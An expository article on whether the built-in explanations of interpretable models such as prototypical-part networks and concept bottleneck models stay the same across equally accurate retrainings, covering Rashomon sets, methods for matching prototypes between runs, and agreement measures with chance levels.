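# Whether built-in explanations stay the same across equally accurate retrainings

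## Built-in explanations and sets of equally accurate models

Two image classifiers can identify bird species with equal accuracy even if one relies mainly on wing pattern and the other mainly on beak shape. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this example to illustrate that the same data often support many models that predict about equally well for different reasons. If both classifiers displayed their reasons, a birdwatcher who submitted the same photograph to each would get the same species with two different explanations, and the accuracy figures would give no ground for preferring either explanation.

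The two classifiers can come from the same team. Training a neural network involves random choices, so running the same training program twice on the same photographs usually produces two different networks. Whether their explanations match is an empirical question, and it matters most for models designed so that the explanation is part of the computation.

### Explanations inside and outside the model

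An explanation is built-in when it is a working part of the model's own computation, so that the model could not make a prediction without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) made this distinction in *This Looks Like That*, which introduced the best-known image classifier of this kind. Their network uses its explanations during classification, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A saliency map, which colours the pixels of a photograph by their estimated influence on the output, is post-hoc because the network would give the same output without it. Other names for the built-in kind include "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design", which Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat as synonyms in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*.

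The main argument for built-in explanations is that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relies on. Post-hoc explanations can fail to do this. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica used an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original.

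A built-in explanation removes the approximation, but it may still not be sensible. Ji and colleagues warn that the intermediate values of such a network can encode spurious correlations unless the designer constrains them, which leads to unstable interpretations. Faithfulness also only relates one trained model to its own explanation, so a classifier that relies on wings and another that relies on beaks can both have perfectly faithful explanations.

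### How a prototypical-part network classifies a bird

Chen and colleagues' prototypical-part network (ProtoPNet) classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. They trained it on CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset of pictures of 200 bird species.

A photograph first passes through the backbone, an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The backbone turns the 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each cell with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each of these 49 vectors corresponds to a patch of the photograph.

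Next come the prototypes, ten per species and so 2,000 in all. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length as the patch vectors. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + c) )

Here c is a tiny positive constant. The similarity is near zero for a distant patch and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 values, which measures how strongly that prototype is present anywhere in the picture. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447.

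A linear layer then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the products for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. In another of Chen and colleagues' worked examples, a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing, and the layer weighted both scores and added them to the woodpecker total. The explanation that a user sees consists of the parts of this calculation: the patch of the new photograph, the training patch it resembles, the similarity and the weight.

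Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the last layer stays frozen, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own species and −0.5 to every other species. Besides the classification error, the loss contains a term that pulls some patch of each training image towards a prototype of the correct species, and another that pushes patches away from prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of its species, so that each prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. The third stage refits only the last layer, with a penalty that drives the weights between prototypes and other species towards zero.

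*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of this model family, lists the usual grounds for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. All three are properties of a single trained network.

Projection is the step to watch when somebody trains a second one. It is winner-takes-all: if two head patches from different photographs lie almost equally close to the learned vector, a slight difference in training decides which of them becomes the prototype, and the user sees a different bird. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct and confident prediction unchanged as long as the prototypes move only a little. The conditions of their theorem limit the distance of the move and do not need the new patch to be the nearest one, so several candidate patches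 may satisfy them equally. (The guarantee is also rather weak. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires the winning total to lead the runner-up by about 14 to 16 points.)

Accuracy hardly changed between retrainings. Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet three times on each of six backbones. Mean accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2% across the backbones, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 percentage points across the three runs. These figures do not show whether the runs also learned the same prototypes of heads and wings.

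### Other models with built-in explanations

A concept bottleneck model first scores human-named features and then computes the label from those scores. The bird version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, before it predicts the species. Training penalises errors in the concepts as well as in the label, so human annotations constrain the concept scores, a constraint that prototypes lack. The weight each concept gets in the final decision can still vary.

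Other networks select or weight parts of their input. In Ji and colleagues' general form, the output is a sum of input features, each multiplied by a coefficient that the network recomputes for every input. With attention, the coefficients are non-negative and add up to one. With a mask, each coefficient is either 0 or 1, so the label depends on, say, ten selected words of a review, and those words are the explanation.

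Older and smaller models exist for tabular data. A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to a case, and the explanation is the path the case takes through them. An additive model has one curve per variable and adds up the values that the curves give for the case. Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable when a person can follow its whole calculation, as with a sparse tree, and they generally prefer such models for tabular data.

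### Breiman's equations and the Rashomon set

Well before any of these networks existed, statisticians knew that good models can conflict. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Breiman's example uses linear regression to find the best equation with five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of them come within 1.0% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations, which would lead an analyst to nearly unrelated conclusions about which variables matter. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other.

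These equations are illustrations and do not come from a named dataset. Breiman also reported results from two small retraining experiments of his own. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a decision tree quite different from the original with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

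Breiman argued against what he called the data modelling culture, in which statisticians assume a form for the process behind the data, fit it, and draw conclusions about nature from the fitted equation. His objection, as Rudin (2025) summarizes it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, is that if many different models are equally good, the data modeller cannot determine which of them generated the data. Interpretable models have the same problem, and they may make drawing such conclusions more tempting. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and described showing a large tree, grown on Colorado court records, to the state's judges. One branch split on District N, where cases took longer. On his way out he heard a judge remark, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Retraining could show whether a tree grown on 97% of the same cases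 would also have split on District N.

Later authors turned the effect into a set with a definition. In the version of Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, with the symbols slightly changed, it reads:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average loss of model f on the data, f\* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance. For example, the loss could be the error rate, with ε set to 0.01. If the best model then errs on 20% of cases, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that errs on 21% or fewer.

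Studies define the set slightly differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, and they distinguish the loss over the whole population from the loss on a sample. Semenova and colleagues use the training data, although the more traditional choice, according to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), is performance on unseen data. Feng and colleagues set ε at 0.03 on a loss that adds label errors to concept errors, a tolerance they equate to about 1.5 percentage points of each. "Equally accurate" therefore means "within a stated tolerance on stated data". The tolerance should be checked before the explanations are compared, because a large one admits less accurate models, and it is unsurprising if their explanations differ.

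No one can list the full set for a neural network. According to Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, researchers usually train models from scratch with different random starting points and discard those that fall outside the tolerance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call the remaining models an empirical Rashomon set and point out that it contains only models that the training procedure reaches.

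The full Rashomon set shows whether an equally good model with different reasons exists, while retraining shows how often ordinary training produces one. A wing model and a beak model may both be in the set even if training finds the wing model 99 times in 100. Methods that deliberately search the set show only that such models exist. For example, in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) froze the backbone and prototypes of a ProtoPNet and looked for alternative last layers with similar performance. When they required a model without prototype 414, the weight on prototype 415, a fairly different one, roughly doubled. The model's reasons changed with almost no loss of performance, but the change came from a user's requirement, and ordinary retraining might never have produced it.

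### What changes when a model is trained again

Retraining means training the same architecture on the same task with a new random seed or a new sample of the data. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices, which in a neural network are typically of three kinds.

Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step, so different starting weights can lead to different final networks. This source of randomness is smaller for ProtoPNet than for a network trained from nothing, because ProtoPNet's backbone starts with filters already trained on the ImageNet collection. The order of the data also matters. The training program adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so reshuffling the examples changes the series of adjustments. Dropout is a third source of randomness. At every step, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units, half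 of them in Apicella and colleagues' experiments, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one. Apicella and colleagues varied these sources one at a time. They caution that fixing every seed does not remove all variation once the software or hardware changes.

Retraining on a new sample of the data differs from retraining with a new seed. The analyst may drop a few per cent of the cases, as Breiman did, or draw a fresh set of the same size. Because the data have changed, a changed explanation could be a reasonable response. With a new seed the data are identical, so any difference in the explanation comes from the training procedure. Some models don't use a seed. An ordinary least-squares regression on a fixed set of variables gives the same result every time it is run on the same data (unless some variables duplicate others), so only the data sample can vary.

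Choices such as the learning rate, how the data is cleaned or when training stops also produce different models of similar quality, and Heilmann and colleagues count them among the sources of the Rashomon set. People can defend or criticise these choices, but they have no reason to prefer one random seed to another.

Much of the literature on unstable explanations is about small changes to the input. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2019 definition by Ghorbani and co-authors, under which an interpretation is fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. Because this definition compares two inputs on one model, it doesn't test whether a retrained model would explain the same input in the same way. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, the coefficients in each of Breiman's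 linear regressions are the same for every input, so changing the input can't change them, but the three equations have almost no variables in common.

### Parameters, predictions and reasons

Equally accurate models can differ in their parameters, predictions and explanations. Apicella and colleagues measure these differences separately because a difference in one is a poor indicator of a difference in another.

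Networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, renumbering a network's internal units and moving their connections with them changes where the weights sit but not what the network computes. Feng and colleagues similarly describe many near-optimal networks as numerically distinct but redundant in their reasoning. A count of the distinct models that reach a given accuracy is therefore not evidence that their explanations differ.

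Equally accurate models can make different predictions. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may be wrong on different tenths of the test cases, in which case they disagree on a fifth of them. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Mean accuracy was around 86%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point or less within each pool. For up to about half of the test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy gave different labels. This measure is strict, because an image counts as disputed even if only one of as many as 100 networks labels it differently. Any two networks with 86% accuracy can differ on at most 28% of the images, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. But if a person's case is disputed, the label it gets depends on a random number used in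 training.

Models can agree on every prediction and still give different reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the two kinds of multiplicity as decoupled, meaning that models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. Feng and colleagues trained several concept bottleneck models with near-equal accuracy on a collection of animal photographs. One recognised beavers almost entirely by features they lack, such as stripes, while another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. The training objective rewarded the models for scoring concepts differently, so the example shows that equally accurate models can differ this way, but not how often plain retraining would produce such differences.

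In a ProtoPNet, the similarities and weights determine the label, so two networks that label a photograph differently must also differ somewhere in their explanations of it. But networks can also reach the same label through many different similarities and weights.

Explanation multiplicity usually means that equally accurate models have different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses the term only when one explanation method gives different answers to the same query on different runs. It studies SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the input features. Some of the variation arises because SHAP compares an input with a random sample of background cases, and a new sample can change the answer even if the trained model stays the same. A trained ProtoPNet has no separate explainer to add such noise and always gives the same photograph the same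 similarities, so when two ProtoPNets explain one photograph differently, the difference comes from the networks.

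## How the explanations of two training runs are compared

To find out whether two ProtoPNets classify a bird as a sparrow for the same reasons, a researcher has to decide which prototype in one network to compare with which in the other. Training doesn't determine this pairing, because the prototypes are numbered arbitrarily and the entries of their vectors mean different things in different networks.

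### Why prototype 7 has no fixed counterpart

Suppose prototype 7 responds to the sparrow's head in one run. In another run, prototype 9 of the same species might respond to the head instead. Renumbering the prototypes doesn't change what the network computes, so the random starting values determine which prototype ends up on the head. Comparing prototypes by number could therefore show no agreement between two networks whose explanations are identical.

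The vectors are just as hard to compare. ProtoPNet uses only the distance between a patch vector z and a prototype p, and a rotation R leaves distances unchanged:

‖Rz − Rp‖ = ‖z − p‖

If a second network had the first network's patch vectors and prototypes, with the same rotation applied to all of them, it would give every photograph the same similarities. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn takes the prototype (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is 0, the value for unrelated directions, even though the prototypes match the same patches in their own networks. Real runs start from the same ImageNet filters, which may keep the axes partly aligned, but ProtoPNet places two small layers with random starting weights between those filters and the prototypes.

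*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes its prototypes before training by giving each species five coordinate axes of its own, and trains only the network that feeds them. An axis number therefore identifies the same species in every run, but not necessarily the same body part. The species score treats the five axes symmetrically, so the axis that responds to beaks in one run may respond to tails in the next.

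### Finding the counterpart

Researchers usually pair the elements of the two sets one to one. Much of the work on this pairing concerns sparse autoencoders, post-hoc tools that rewrite a trained network's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies them to networks that solve physics equations, uses a typical method. It computes the cosine between every direction in one run and every direction in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest total cosine. It measures agreement by the mean cosine of the matched pairs and the share of pairs with cosines above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

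A simpler rule gives each direction its nearest neighbour in the other run, even if several directions share a neighbour. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes one-to-one matching as more principled but finds little difference in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two rules also produced nearly identical sets of matched features. The choice of rule may matter more with ten prototypes per species than with these autoencoders, which can have tens of thousands of directions.

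One-to-one matching goes wrong when two runs represent the same concepts with different numbers of prototypes. *SEMASIA* (2026) compared an encoder that had a single prototype for transport with one that spread the same concepts over several clusters. Because the Hungarian algorithm had to give every prototype exactly one partner, it produced an incoherent pair. The same could happen if a ProtoPNet has one head prototype and its retrained version has separate prototypes for the eye and the beak. A low matching score would then exaggerate the difference between the explanations.

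Directions from two autoencoders can be compared by cosine if both were trained on the same layer of the same network, because they share its axes. Two ProtoPNets do not share axes, so their prototypes have to be compared by what they do. One way is to show both networks the same photographs, record each prototype's similarity to every photograph, and match prototypes by the correlation between their similarity scores. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared autoencoders by matching their features once by direction and once by activations on 50,000 ImageNet images, and the methods under study ranked the same both times. This gives some support for using activations where directions cannot be compared, although the two approaches could have matched different pairs and still produced the same ranking.

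Prototypes can also be compared through projection, which ties each ProtoPNet prototype to a patch of a training photograph. If two prototypes project to the same patch of the same photograph, they almost certainly show the user the same thing. This test of agreement is too strict, because two head patches from different photographs would count as a mismatch. A looser comparison uses the 15 bird parts whose locations are marked in CUB-200-2011, counting how many prototypes fall on the beak or the wing in each run. *Diverse by Design* (2026) assigns a prototype to a part when its active region covers more than a set share of that part. The paper uses this to describe one model at a time, but the same assignment would also let one compare two runs by part.

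Even well-matched pairs may behave differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed one feature from an image encoder, separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. Li also made altered copies in which each direction stayed the same but responded to different inputs. Every matched pair in this test had a cosine of 1, but none passed. A comparable check for a ProtoPNet would measure each prototype's contribution to the species score, which is its similarity multiplied by its weight.

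### Overlap between lists

Many explanations are effectively short lists of what mattered most. If A and B are the sets of the k highest-scoring features in two runs, the top-k overlap is

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

The overlap ranges from 0 to 1. Features that are words, pixels or table columns are the same in every run, so they don't need to be matched. Apicella and colleagues calculate the overlap only for pairs of networks that predict the same class for the input, so that a difference in the predicted class isn't counted as a difference in the explanation.

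If both lists were k features drawn at random from d, each feature in one list would appear in the other with probability k/d, so the overlap expected by chance is k/d. Apicella and colleagues used lists containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features, so chance level is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. An overlap of 0.30 would be six times chance level on the shortest lists but only 1.2 times chance level on the longest.

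Jaccard distance compares the shared entries with all the entries that appear in either set:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A Jaccard distance of 0 means two sets are identical, and 1 means they share nothing. Two top-three lists that share two features have an overlap of 0.67 but a Jaccard distance of 0.50, so readers need to know which measure a study used. Unlike top-k overlap, Jaccard distance works for sets of different sizes, such as the tests in two decision trees. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated or a Property that can be Managed?* (2026) uses Jaccard similarity, which is 1 minus the distance, to compare the structure of trees from 20 seeds. It measures the spread of their predictions separately, on 100 held-out rows. Measuring the two separately is useful because two trees can apply the same tests in a different order and still sort every case identically.

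### An example with three prototypes

In this invented example, runs A and B each have three prototypes for one species, and the table gives the correlation between their similarities on a shared set of photographs.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Comparing prototypes that have the same number gives similarities of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.60, a mean of 0.55. The nearest-neighbour rule matches both A1 and A2 to B2 and leaves B1 unmatched. Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, the best joins A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.30 and a mean of 0.77. A2 is paired with its second-closest match because pairing B2 with A2 instead of A1 would lower the total.

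The next step uses a photograph that played no part in the matching. Each prototype gets a list of the five patches, out of 49, that resemble it most. If the lists of A1 and B2 share four patches, those of A2 and B1 share three, and those of A3 and B3 share one, the overlaps are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.53. The Jaccard distances are 0.33, 0.57 and 0.89. Unrelated lists would have an average overlap of 5/49, or about 0.10, so the mean overlap is roughly five times chance level. The overlap for A3 and B3 is about twice chance level, but this is weak evidence of similarity because two random lists of this length share at least one patch 43% of the time.

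The chance level of k/d is too low because it assumes that every patch is equally likely to make the list, when most prototypes probably respond more to the bird than to the sky. If the bird fills 20 patches and both lists include only those patches, unrelated lists would share 5/20, or 0.25, on average, which is more than A3 and B3 share. A better method is to compute the overlap for deliberately wrong pairs, such as A1 with B3, and measure how far the matched pairs exceed it. Li ran a control of this kind by shuffling the matches among trained features, and no shuffled pair passed the output test.

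Matching also raises agreement by itself, because the algorithm picks the best of all possible pairings, and it would do so even with random prototypes. Li checked for this by matching features to autoencoders whose directions stayed random throughout training, and again no pair passed. Measuring the overlap on new photographs, as in the example, also gives some protection.

### Attention, graphs, whole layers and curves

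Attention weights form a probability distribution over the words of a text. The usual way to compare two such distributions p and q is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The sums run over the words. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when no word receives weight in both. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69, so values from different studies may not be on the same scale. If one network gives three words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.37. A low value can be misleading for long texts. When two networks spread their attention almost evenly over 200 words, the divergence is close to 0 even if their top-ten lists have no word in common.

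Some models explain themselves with a graph whose arrows show which concept influences which. The structural Hamming distance between two graphs on the same concepts counts the edges that only one of them contains:

SHD = |E₁ \ E₂| + |E₂ \ E₁|

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two sets of edges. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses this count of differing edges to compare learned causal graphs. Other versions count a reversed arrow as one difference instead of two. Larger graphs tend to have larger distances, so *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* (2025), whose networks have 8 to 109 nodes, prefers scores that do not grow with network size. Four differing edges are a much larger change in a graph of five edges than in a graph of 100. Dividing the distance by the number of edges that appear in either graph removes most of this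 problem and gives the Jaccard distance between the two edge sets.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and co-authors used to compare whole layers of networks, avoids matching altogether. Let X be a table with one row per photograph and one column per prototype of run A, and let Y be the same table for run B. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

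where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is high when photographs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other, and renumbering or rotating the columns doesn't change it. That is convenient for comparing layers but a drawback for comparing explanations. Suppose run A has a head score and a wing score that are uncorrelated and equally variable, while run B has their sum and their difference. CKA is then a perfect 1, yet each of run B's scores has a correlation of only about 0.71, ignoring sign, with each of run A's. A user of run B would see two features that mix heads and wings. CKA can also be high for unrelated networks if there are fewer photographs than prototypes, so it needs a chance level like any other measure.

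For additive models, the comparison is between curves. If R runs produce the curves f₁ to f_R for, say, age, their spread at age v is the average difference over all pairs of runs:

spread(v) = mean of |f_r(v) − f_s(v)| over all pairs r ≠ s

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* applies this formula to a single feature's score across runs. Repeating the calculation at each point along the horizontal axis gives the spread of the whole curve. If three runs assign contributions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 to age 40, the spread there is 0.33. The curves need to be centred first, because adding a constant to the age curve and subtracting the same constant from the income curve changes both curves but no predictions. The spread should also be compared with the curve's range, since 0.33 is minor if the curve runs from −5 to 5 but serious if it runs from 0 to 0.5.

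### "Consistency" and "stability" scores describe one network

Papers on prototype networks often report a "consistency score" and a "stability score". Both test a single trained network and, despite their names, don't measure agreement across runs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*.

For a prototype j and a test photograph x of its species, Huang and colleagues draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point most similar to the prototype. They then record which of the 15 annotated bird parts lie inside the box as a list o(j, x) of zeros and ones. The average of these lists over all test photographs of the species, a(j), shows how often each part fell inside the box. With M prototypes in the network, the consistency score is

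consistency = (1/M) Σⱼ 1{ largest entry of a(j) ≥ 0.8 }

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A prototype thus counts as consistent if some part, such as the beak, lies in its box in at least 80% of the photographs. The stability score compares each photograph with a copy that contains added random noise ξ:

stability = (1/M) Σⱼ [ share of photographs x with o(j, x) = o(j, x + ξ) ]

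ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15.1% and 31.6% on five backbones, and its stability was between 53.8% and 60.4%. If most prototypes do not stay on one part within a single network, it is often unclear whether a retrained network has a prototype for "the same part".

Each score is computed from a single network, so it doesn't measure whether two networks give the same explanations. One ProtoPNet whose prototypes all stay on heads and another whose prototypes all stay on wings could each score 100% on both measures. Conversely, two identical copies of a network would give identical explanations even if each had a consistency of 15.1%. Huang and colleagues trained their own model with four seeds, but they averaged the scores over the runs, which shows how well a typical run does without comparing prototypes between seeds.

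Recent papers also check one trained model at a time. Carretero and colleagues report a consistency of 50.5 and a stability of 75.9 for OPAL on CUB-200-2011, both second-best in their comparison. They trained with three seeds and used them to report the mean and spread of accuracy. *ProtoQuant* (2026) measures a prototype's purity, which is the share of its ten most similar patches that show the same part. It also measures how far the prototype's location, score and rank shift when the background changes. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, add a distinctiveness score, which is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of prototypes of the same species in one photograph.

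*Prototype-based Self-Supervised Multimodal Learning for PPG and Accelerometry Signals* (2025), a paper on pulse and motion signals from wearable sensors, compares prototypes across ten seeds. It concludes that the prototypes are reproducible because their scatter plots show nearly identical cluster shapes. This is weak evidence, because individual prototypes can differ even when the clusters have the same shape, and a visual comparison doesn't show how much similarity to expect by chance.

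Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, define the terms differently. Co-12 is a list of twelve properties of a good explanation, all beginning with "co". One of them, "consistency", requires identical inputs to have identical explanations however the model was implemented. The test is to train models with different starting weights or data orders. Huang and colleagues' stability score measures sensitivity to noise, which falls under "continuity" in Co-12. Their consistency score is closest to what Nauta and Seifert call the homogeneity of a prototype.

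Nauta and Seifert cite only two checks across runs. One examined the latent distances of prototypes in ProtoTree, a model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. The other examined ProtoPool, a model in which species share prototypes, and found negligible differences between runs in the distribution of that sharing. But two networks can share prototypes equally often and have none in common. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend measuring how much the randomness of training affects both classifications and explanations, and comparing these effects in prototype models and ordinary black-box classifiers. They also note that careful code can remove most of this randomness, though it takes more computing time. Removing it makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the explanation would change with another seed.

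### Requirements for a sound test

Researchers should fix the accuracy tolerance before they look at the explanations. Otherwise they can widen it to include models that disagree or narrow it to exclude them. Apicella and colleagues chose their range of tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, after preliminary experiments, but they examined ten values across it and based their conclusions on the whole range, which leaves less room for a convenient choice. Researchers should also fix the threshold for agreement in advance. Li set the output test's threshold before measuring the main settings and labelled every later analysis as post hoc.

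Accuracy and agreement should both be measured on held-out data. Neural networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, so models of unequal quality can look equally accurate on those examples. If the method involves matching, it is best to match on one part of the held-out data and measure agreement on another.

The number of runs matters more than the number of pairs. Five runs yield ten pairs, but *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* points out that these pairs are not independent. One unusual run appears in four of the ten. Error bars that treat the pairs as independent will be too narrow, so resampling whole runs is safer.

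Every measure needs a chance level, and the choice of measure can change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compares observed differences with two random models. One divides a fixed amount of importance among the features at random, and the other randomly perturbs a shared ranking. On a set of 45,000 credit records, the ordinary distance between two lists of SHAP scores exceeded its random reference in about 0% of comparisons. For the same explanations, the Jaccard distance between the top-three lists exceeded its reference in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them. A loan applicant who sees only the top three reasons would notice a change in that list, so the Jaccard distance is more relevant to them.

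Finally, a test has to separate variation in training from variation in the explainer. The same paper writes its definition of explanation multiplicity as a probability. Let φ and φ′ be the explanations from two independent runs of the same procedure on the same case, and let δ measure their disagreement. Multiplicity is present at level (τ, α) if

Pr[ δ(φ, φ′) > τ ] ≥ α

With α = 0.2, for example, at least a fifth of all pairs of runs must differ by more than the threshold τ, which comes from the random reference. A run includes training and explaining, so the paper gives each its own seed. Changing only the training seed shows how much of the disagreement comes from the model, and changing only the explainer seed shows how much comes from SHAP. The model generally accounted for more of the disagreement on the small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while the explainer accounted for more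 on the two with about 45,000 records.

Built-in explanations usually have no explainer seed to vary, but they can still depend on how they are displayed. According to Nauta and Seifert, the design of a prototype explanation guarantees the faithfulness of every part except the step that turns a prototype's vector into a picture. They also say that newer methods locate the relevant pixels more precisely than ProtoPNet's original method. Two runs therefore need the same display method, because otherwise their pictures may differ even if the networks do not.

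## What mathematics shows about the explanations that accuracy permits

Even a model with two weights shows why equally accurate models can give different explanations, and for a model that small, an exact formula gives how much they can differ. Extending the formula to thousands of weights lets researchers start from one trained ProtoPNet and compute many alternatives that are about as good.

### Two correlated measurements

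Suppose an ornithologist predicts a bird's mass from the lengths of its wing and its tail. She first standardises both lengths, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the birds, and finds that their correlation is r. Her model is

predicted mass = w₁ · wing + w₂ · tail

The two terms are the model's built-in explanation because they show how much of the prediction comes from the wing and how much from the tail.

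Now take the weights with the lowest mean squared error and move an amount d from the tail to the wing. Each prediction changes by d · (wing − tail). At the best weights, the remaining errors are uncorrelated with both lengths (otherwise some other weights would do better), so the mean squared error rises by exactly the mean square of that change:

increase in error = d² · mean of (wing − tail)² = d²(1 + 1 − 2r) = 2d²(1 − r)

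The error added by the swap approaches zero as r approaches 1, because the swap then replaces one measurement with a near copy of it. Raising both weights by d adds 2d²(1 + r) to the error, an amount that grows with the correlation.

Let the best weights be 0.5 and 0.5 and the lowest error 1, and let the ornithologist accept any model whose error is at most 1% higher. Setting each cost equal to 0.01 gives these limits:

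| Correlation r | Wing weight, if the tail weight compensates | Sum of the weights, if both move together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.99 | −0.21 to 1.21 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

At r = 0.99 one of the weights can turn negative, so one acceptable model may predict a lighter bird from a longer tail while another predicts a heavier one. The sum of the weights hardly changes. The data determine the joint effect of the two lengths but give little information about how to divide it between them.

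For a bird whose wing and tail are both one standard deviation above average, the models with weights (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82) both predict exactly 1. Most of the prediction comes from the wing in the first model and from the tail in the second. Only birds with long wings and short tails, or the reverse, could separate the two models, and such birds are rare when the correlation is high. Because d depends on the square root of the tolerance, cutting the tolerance to a quarter of a per cent only halves the range.

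The ambiguity remains when a feature's importance is measured by its effect on accuracy. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) uses a measure called model reliance, the rise in error when a feature's values are replaced with random draws from the same distribution. By its formula for linear models, the best bird model at r = 0.95 has a reliance of 0.5 on both the wing and the tail. With weights of 0.82 and 0.18, reliance is 1.31 on the wing and 0.07 on the tail, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

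Dong and Rudin recommend examining the importance of several features jointly across all good models. They illustrate this with a thought experiment about the COMPAS data, in which race may be important only in models that rely little on age and criminal history. An analyst who examined only one model could easily miss this relationship.

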